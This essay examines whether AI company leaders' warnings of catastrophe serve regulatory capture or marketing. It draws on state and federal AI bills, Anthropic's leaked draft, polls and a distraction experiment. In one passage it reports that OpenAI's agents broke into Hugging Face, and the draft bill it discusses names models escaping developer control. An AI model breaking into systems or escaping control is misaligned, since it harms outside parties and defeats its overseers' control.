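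In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and the chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. But Ng also says that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about a policy's effects. Yandle's story fits AI a little awkwardly, because someone like Amodei would have to be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

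In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman coined the term "raising rivals' costs" and showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), for example, a small coal company alleged that large, mechanised mines had agreed with the miners' union on wages that small mines, which needed more labour, could not afford. Critics have similarly interpreted Philip Morris's support for tobacco regulation and DuPont's support for phasing out CFCs.

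### When a rule helps a large company

Suppose complying with an AI safety law costs every company $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half for one that takes in $100 million.

The large company has still lost $50 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it breaks even once the law brings it $250 million in new sales, which is only half a percent of its revenue. If three start-ups with sales of $100 million each closed and their customers switched to the large company, that would be enough.

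An exemption for small developers changes this completely. The main duties in California's SB 53, a law of 2025, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. With that threshold, the same $50 million cost falls like this:

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
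| $100 million | 50% | 0% |

The start-up now pays nothing, while the large company's $50 million expense gives every small rival a cost advantage. Whether safety rules protect large companies from start-ups therefore depends partly on where the threshold is set.

But the exemption doesn't help the company with $1 billion in revenue, which is much too big to qualify and still pays 5 percent. A market leader has most reason to fear challengers of this kind. Whether a start-up is exempt also depends on how lawmakers measure size. A new company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells anything, so a threshold based on computing power may cover a start-up that one based on revenue would exempt.

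### How to prove capture

It is much easier to tell a story about capture than to show that it happened. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers reach for the explanation whenever regulation disappoints them. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, one must:

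1. say what the public interest required, in a way that others can challenge;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to plausibly help cause it.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a letter that scholars have quoted for decades as proof of capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected and contains no evidence of how the commission behaved.

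Such a letter would, however, be extremely useful for understanding why a chief executive warns of extinction. That question is about his intentions, not the policy question of whether the government has been captured, and a failed attempt at capture would reveal his intentions just as well as a successful one.

Another of their examples is closer to the AI companies' situation. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that laws are hard to change and that the public may have supported this one. Anthropic's support for compulsory tests it already runs is similarly ambiguous, since a company will usually favour a practice it adopted because it thought the practice was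 good.

Carpenter also distinguishes capture that keeps competitors out from what he calls corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. The popular story about AI warnings concerns the first kind. Specialists seem to worry more about the second. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts were mainly concerned about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels of influence most often:

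| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Still, warnings of extinction would matter most through agenda-setting. A chief executive who gets legislators to spend their time on future catastrophes may avoid rules about copyright or data centres without asking for any barrier against start-ups.

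The industry's past also offers some evidence against the popular story. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, yet concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competition in recent decades. It adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens might also try to sway a regulator.

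### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured a federal agency to license the most capable AI models, but that the rules should not slow down small companies and open-source developers. That month he also said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, though he withdrew the remark within days. *Time* magazine reported in June that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften the Act. The company had sent them a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

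Some of OpenAI's objections may have been sound, since a general-purpose model is harder to classify than software that screens job applicants. But the company was asking for lighter rules in Brussels, where legislation was close to passing, while Altman asked for strict rules in Washington, where none was close to passing.

The American states provide a better comparison, because several companies had to respond to the same bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against catastrophes, and could have made them liable if one occurred. SB 53, which followed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating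 changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| RAISE Act | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

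Trade groups whose members included Google and Meta lobbied against the two later bills. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's own. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, which would have applied to his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, objecting, among other things, that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

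The popular story that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors fits OpenAI, Google and Meta badly, because all three fought SB 1047. The bill would have spared nearly every start-up's models but bound any newcomer who tried to catch up, so a company that wanted such a barrier should have welcomed it.

The regulatory capture explanation fits Anthropic somewhat better because it backed several laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar law in Illinois. But it offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators removed a proposed new state agency and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm had occurred. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, partly because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes,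 one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it did not apply to those companies. Neither episode looks like an attempt to burden start-ups. More recently, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

Companies have also lobbied over federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws. Even a company that welcomed regulation might want this, because one rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. But pre-emption can also remove strict state laws without putting much in their place. In March 2025 both OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for it. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that summer, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted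 99 to 1 to remove it.

The companies and their investors have put far more money into politics since then. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave in his own name. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In the same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Most of this early money therefore came from people who wanted less regulation, including Brockman, even though OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licences. This looks much more like corrosive capture than an attempt to use regulation to keep competitors out.

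### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gives the best look so far at how an AI company writes rules for itself. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its ideas in the form of a bill (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The first part of the capture story therefore happened here, since a company warned of catastrophe and congressional offices asked it what the law should say.

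The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

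Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's version was weaker in several ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
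- To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, with no matching instruction to consider the harm of releasing it.
- State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

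The draft also fell short of Amodei's public proposals. In June he compared AI models to aircraft and suggested that, if private organisations did the testing, the government should authorise and inspect those organisations, and they should follow fixed standards. Anthropic described the leaked draft as a translation of its June proposals, but the draft omitted this safeguard.

Self-interest is an obvious explanation, though not the kind Andreessen had in mind. These provisions would have protected every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals, and put no new burden on start-ups. Hashim thinks the draft reflects the fears of a company that the executive branch had already targeted. That is plausible, since Amodei had called in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A sincere company could fear both dangerous models and vindictive officials, but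 the draft was much more thorough in protecting the company from officials than in protecting the public from dangerous models.

Cimino said that the wording on pre-emption was not precise enough and Anthropic would change it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the same promise. Cimino also said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, because a draft shows Congress what a company would settle for, and he thought Anthropic was willing to settle for too little.

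### Amodei's outline and its critics

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a stricter law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and training.
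3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
5. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. In six weeks, Amodei had thus moved a long way from the leaked draft on licensing, blocking and pre-emption. The outline is only a set of principles, and the October episode is a good reason to wait for a bill's text.

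David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture because of its fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen also quote him as saying that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. This second objection describes the $50 million example without the exemption. If the law covered only companies near the frontier, a firm that adapted a small model to read insurance claims would owe nothing, and that part of Sacks's objection would fail.

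VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This reply undermines the other one. If small models are dangerous enough to regulate, small developers will have to pay to comply, and Sacks is right about who can afford to. If the law exempts them, it protects competition but leaves out some of the danger, as Newsom complained about SB 1047. Amodei chooses the exemption in his outline, which suggests he isn't trying to crush start-ups.

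The companies near the frontier would bear most of the direct burden, though not equally. A wait of 60 to 90 days is long when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the most capable model triggers the wait, the company in front loses time while the others catch up. If every company near the frontier has to wait after each advance, their order changes less. A newcomer would be free of the rules while it was far behind, but as it approached the frontier it would have to meet all five requirements at once, possibly before it had much revenue. Whom the law favoured would therefore depend largely on how it defined "near the frontier".

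Developers of open-weight models have more to fear. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can monitor customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An evaluator might therefore reasonably approve a model for hosted access but reject it for open release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn most of their AI revenue from hosted access, so they would gain if the law kept the most capable open models off the market. Sacks's insurance firm could lose, because it may rely on an open model that someone else paid to train. American law could also stop American companies from releasing open weights without stopping Chinese ones. These points don't show that openly releasing a very dangerous model would be wise, but restricting open release is the part of the outline where Anthropic's stated fears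 best suit its commercial interest.

Karpf objected for a different reason in September, when he argued in response to Amodei's first essay that even a sincere executive should not design the rules for his own industry. He thought all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic, for example by making its existing tests compulsory for everyone. He also expected the company to revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. He preferred the approach of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who wanted the agency to use the powers it already had.

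Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators would depend on the AI companies if the companies paid them at that level, and that if someone else paid them a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at the companies. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, and said that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

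The November outline addresses some of this, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. One proposal is also a long wait for whoever has the best model, and Karpf himself thought Anthropic was winning the race, which makes it harder to maintain that every proposal benefits Anthropic. But his question about salaries remains open, and he seems to have been right to ask it, since the leaked draft let companies pay their evaluators. His broader point applies even to honest experts. Where they work tends to shape how they see the public interest, so legislators need advice from people the companies don't employ.

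Accusing others of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. The LessWrong page on *reverse regulatory capture* uses the term for an industry's habit of alleging capture to avoid regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and helps to fund a campaign against state rules, and Sacks made his career as a venture capitalist. Both men are open to the same suspicion of self-interest that they raise about Amodei, though they could still be right about his outline.

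### What capture predicts

If AI leaders warn of catastrophe to win favourable rules, they should ask for requirements with high fixed costs and low thresholds, and resist exemptions for small rivals. They should prefer audits and licences to liability or limits on speed, which hurt a market leader most. Their private drafts should also be more favourable to their own companies than their public essays are. Anthropic's leaked bill fits this last prediction well, but it is a poor fit for the first one, about costs, thresholds and exemptions.

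If the warnings are tactical, they should also become quieter when they stop being useful. By late 2026 they had won the companies little support in the federal government. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability. A purely tactical chief executive might have changed his message by then, or he might have kept it with the next Congress in mind. According to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), members of the Congress elected in November want strict AI rules, although any law would have to survive a presidential veto.

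Congress will give the companies a chance to comment on actual bills. If Anthropic supports a bill with a real limit on the speed of AI development, licensed evaluators and an exemption for small developers, regulatory capture will become a poor explanation of its warnings. If it praises the bill's principles but lobbies to remove the parts that would slow it down, the critics will have a much stronger case.

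## Marketing: danger as proof of power

A warning that wins no favourable law could still help a company to sell AI, raise money or avoid awkward questions. People who dismiss the warnings as marketing usually have at least one of three claims in mind:

- Warnings persuade people that the product is powerful. For this to work, customers and investors must treat danger as evidence of ability, and the danger must not put them off.
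- A reputation for caution sets one company apart. Buyers must believe that AI is risky in general and that this company's AI is less so.
- Talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Nobody has to buy anything, but legislators, journalists or voters must worry about a future catastrophe and therefore do less about harms such as fraud or pollution.

Critics often treat separate claims about extinction talk as one. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), describes it as both a demand for investment and a fantasy that hides the damage AI is already doing. Both could be true, but they assume different audiences and require different evidence. A company also can't easily present the same model as powerful enough to fear and safe, so it has to attribute the danger to AI in general and the caution to itself.

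### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes it as criticism that relies on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. One of its examples is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act reflected fears of mass emotional manipulation, which assumed the software worked as advertised, until campaigners turned attention to the harm it was actually causing.

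Vinsel was complaining about critics, but others now apply his word to the companies. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. This is a more serious charge, because Jones accuses executives of promoting themselves, whereas a critic who repeats hype may simply be mistaken. Jones also says that nothing the industry has warned of, including loss of control, has happened. That was no longer true by October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

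Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a gentler version of the case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He argues that AI companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify their valuations, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. People who believe AI can wipe out civilisation will presumably trust it with routine work such as email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors. In April, the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, observed that Altman and his peers had moved on from warning about existential risk to warning that AI would destroy jobs.

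Serazio says that the doomsday talk is part of the sell, "intentional or not", and that the danger may also be real. These qualifications are sensible, but they make his argument much less useful for explaining why leaders give warnings, because a sincere warning could also raise sales. Marketing explains a warning only if the leader expects it to raise sales and gives it at least partly for that reason.

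The accusation is older than ChatGPT. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the charge that Musk was warning about AI to increase sales. It replies that he had given $10 million to research on beneficial AI two years before critics first accused him of using such warnings to win the technical race. This reply is weak because $10 million is a small sum for Musk and a donation can also be good publicity. The survey argues more convincingly that an obscure and unintuitive danger would have been an odd choice of subject for the think tanks and non-profits raising the alarm if they only wanted money.

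### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and declined to publish the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If OpenAI was seeking publicity, investors are a more plausible audience than customers, since it had no product to sell at the time and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019.

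Other companies have also restricted AI tools because of possible misuse. Meta withheld a speech generator called Voicebox in 2023, although its leaders do not generally warn of extinction, and OpenAI limited access to a voice-cloning tool in 2024.

The accusation returned on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic said that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media-criticism group FAIR, agreed with Brian Phillips of *The Ringer* that the industry had used this tactic before. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared it to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to describe how IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about buying from competitors. Anthropic, however, was making people nervous about its own model, so the comparison works only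 if nervous customers buy from Anthropic because it seems more careful than its competitors.

Withholding a model is some evidence that a company believes its own warnings, because it loses sales while its rivals catch up. The evidence is much weaker if the company lacked the computing power to offer the model widely anyway. Observers can judge such a decision by whether outside testers find the same danger and by what prompts the eventual release. A worried company should wait for better safeguards, while one that wanted attention might release the model as soon as a rival launched something similar.

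GPT-2's record makes it reasonable to doubt later announcements, but it doesn't prove them wrong. A company that was too cautious about a weak model in 2019 could be right about a far stronger one in 2026.

### Whether fear sells

Few industries advertise by saying that their product may kill the customer. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper on the possibility that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, and explaining that nothing can be done while less cautious car makers exist. Newport means this as a criticism of the companies, but it is also the best objection to the idea that the warnings are marketing. If frightening buyers increased sales, some other industry would probably do it too.

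One reply is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a truck fire, would hurt people whether or not they had bought the product. An office manager who refuses to buy a chatbot remains just as exposed to rogue AI, so the warning gives him no selfish reason to refuse.

Investors may also hear the message differently from everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor values a company at $1 trillion. A warning then convinces him that there is a 10 percent chance of AI destroying everything, including his shares, but also that the company will be worth $1.2 trillion if this does not happen:

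0.9 × $1.2 trillion = $1.08 trillion

The warning has raised his valuation by 8 percent. It would raise his valuation by some amount whenever it increased the value he expects without a catastrophe by more than about 11 percent. He might not even deduct anything for the risk of catastrophe, because keeping his money out of the company would not save him. Still, this is only an argument that fear could attract investors.

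AI companies' adverts suggest that they don't expect talk of danger to attract consumers. The companies could warn of extinction in their adverts if they thought it would sell subscriptions, but Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and helping to write fan letters.

The public seems to have taken the warnings mostly as a reason to restrain the industry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted the leaders' claim that AI could destroy humanity. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. More people expected AI to do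 harm than good in their daily lives. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. These polls can't show that the executives' warnings caused the fear, which could equally have come from news of hacking or lost jobs, but if the warnings were meant to advertise AI to the public, they worked badly.

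The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) relays a report by Newport that investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying the customers they needed. This is weak evidence because it is a content-marketing firm's account of what Newport heard from others. By the end of June, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) described a softer tone about jobs. If investors did want fewer warnings before Anthropic's share sale, Amodei's September essay is hard to explain as an attempt to please them.

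An experiment could settle some of this, but there seems to be none on whether an executive's warning of extinction raises trust in his company or the price people will pay for its products. The nearest studies test other messages:

- *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested risk warnings that appear during conversations with a chatbot. Afterwards 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious about its answers, checking them more or trusting them less. Their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed.
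- *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that describing language models as machines or tools influenced people's trust in the models' answers. It did not test warnings of danger.

In a proper test, some people would see a chief executive's warning, others would see the same warning from an academic with nothing to sell, and others would see a cheerful product announcement or nothing at all. Participants would then rate how well they think the product does ordinary work and have the chance to spend real money on it. Ideally, they would include corporate buyers and professional investors, because the power claim is mostly about them.

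### Caution as a selling point

The caution claim has somewhat better support, at least for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. A bank choosing an AI supplier worries far more about leaked records and embarrassing mistakes than about extinction, but it may infer that a company that worries about extinction will also be careful with the bank's records.

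Warning of danger can also make a company's promises more believable. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he had mostly talked about risks partly because AI companies that praise their technology's benefits can sound like propagandists. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) regards this as Amodei's way of exempting himself from criticism of AI hype before producing a good deal of it. That seems a fair description of the effect, but an honest person might also want to avoid sounding like a propagandist, so the explanation doesn't reveal his motive.

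In August 2026, Amodei argued that curing cancer would win back public trust but a glitzy, positive campaign would not (quoted in Willison, 2026). He accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises and thought people should criticise them for that instead of for their messaging.

A reputation for caution is valuable only while rivals lack one. When Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, they made Anthropic look less unusual. A law forcing every company to run Anthropic's tests would have the same effect, so a company that mainly wanted to stand out should be unenthusiastic about it. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing is therefore slight evidence against the marketing explanation, though compulsory testing could suit a company seeking regulatory capture.

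### The distraction claim

Natasha Lennard sets aside what the executives believe, arguing that talk of existential risk is convenient for them either way. She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI. According to an essay in Undark, executives have reason to prefer the larger danger because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists copyright and surveillance among the questions companies can avoid this way.

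The claim was already common in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that each step of the argument needs evidence. For example, technology executives may dominate discussions of AI policy, but probably because they already had power and money. The paper adds that concern about future dangers can strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

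*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. An adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

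| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
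| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harm, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. One just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the larger third study did not reproduce that result. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

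This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about politics. Participants could give high ratings to both kinds of harm, but a Senate committee can't use the same hearing time for both extinction and copyright. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on legislators or newspaper editors, whose time is limited and whose choices matter more. Lennard's own examples suggest that any distraction was not very effective in 2026, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing while the warnings were loudest.

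The experiments are also relevant to the power claim. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, which is different from thinking it was good at useful work. The second study also measured how powerful people thought AI was, but the paper's main text does not report the result.

### The stock market in autumn 2026

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September, and AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday. If warnings impress investors, shares might have been expected to rise. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) links the fall to fears that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt companies and curb adoption.

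Anthropic was then considering a share sale at a valuation of around $2 trillion. It sold shares in November for $83 each. They closed the first day at $97.17, which implied a value of about $1.8 trillion, counting shares not yet issued to employees and others, based on figures in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026). By the same calculation, the offering price implied about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the valuation discussed in September. The next morning the shares fell 6.4 percent to $90.94 before the market opened.

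Investors had reasons other than the warnings to be cautious. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that third-quarter figures implied slower growth, which was likely to limit the valuation. Randall attributes the fall after the first day to selling across the sector rather than to any news about Anthropic. Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD also fell that morning, and Anthropic's shares were still almost 10 percent above the offering price.

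Economists separate such causes with an event study, which compares a share's movement with what the wider market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (the share's usual sensitivity to the market × the market's return)

If a share usually moves 1.5 percent for each 1 percent move in the market, it should fall 3 percent when the market falls 2 percent. If it falls 4 percent after a warning instead, its abnormal return is −1 percent. But if the share often strays 2.5 percent from its expected return on an ordinary day, a single result of this size could easily be chance. Averaging over 25 unrelated warnings would cut the typical error to 0.5 percent, small enough for a real effect of 1 percent to begin to stand out.

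The September essay is poorly suited to such a study. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and companies that did, such as Alphabet and Nvidia, also earn money from many things other than frontier AI models. On the same Saturday, *Fortune* published an interview in which Altman called taking OpenAI public "ill-advised" for now, so Monday's prices reflected both pieces of news. When Amodei published his outline for a law on 30 November, Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to establish how they normally behave.

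The essay also combined a warning with a proposal to slow down. Investors could decide that AI was more powerful than they had thought and still sell, because they expected fewer new products. In a good study, researchers would compare warnings that propose a slowdown with warnings that don't, and would choose them all before looking at the prices.

The analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would necessarily see the September calls to slow down as a negative, since the companies weren't promising to stop training models or increasing their use of computing power. In the eleven months to August, Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity. In Luria's view, investors could treat the calls as empty talk. The warnings would then impress investors only if they believed the leaders' claims about AI's power while ignoring their talk of restraint.

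### How to recognise marketing

A company that releases a model every two months is never more than about a month from a launch, so a critic can connect almost any warning to a product. If leaders warn to make their products seem powerful, though, their warnings should cluster around launches and fundraising more than chance would produce, focus on the company's newest model, and fade when customers become frightened. Executives should also exaggerate their fears in public, but Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeteo that many executives tone down their fears for the press.

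A company that warns about AI to advertise its own caution can be expected to describe its rivals as reckless and try to keep its safety methods to itself. If its aim is to distract people from present harms, it can be expected to warn most loudly when critics press it about those harms, and to oppose rules on them while welcoming rules on remote ones.

If the warnings are marketing, their timing should also fit the company's needs. Amodei published his proposal for stricter laws eleven days after Anthropic's flotation, when the company had already raised $81 billion. The timing is slight evidence against the idea that he was warning people to sell them shares, though the company still has a share price to look after.

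## Moral licensing and self-serving belief

A leader who warns of catastrophe to get a law passed or sell shares is aware of his motive. A sincere leader might become a little more reckless because he has given the warning (moral licensing), or might have persuaded himself that AI is dangerous mainly in other people's hands (self-serving belief). Psychologists and economists have run experiments on both, though not on the heads of AI companies. Moral licensing is the more fashionable idea, but the evidence for self-serving belief seems considerably firmer.

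### Credit and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two proposed ways a good deed could make a later bad one easier. In the "moral credits" account, a good deed raises a person's opinion of himself above the level he needs to feel decent, so he can do something he considers a bit wrong and still feel decent. In the "moral credentials" account, the good deed changes how he interprets the second act, so it doesn't seem wrong to him. For example, a manager who has just shown that he isn't sexist can prefer a man for the next job without suspecting himself of sexism.

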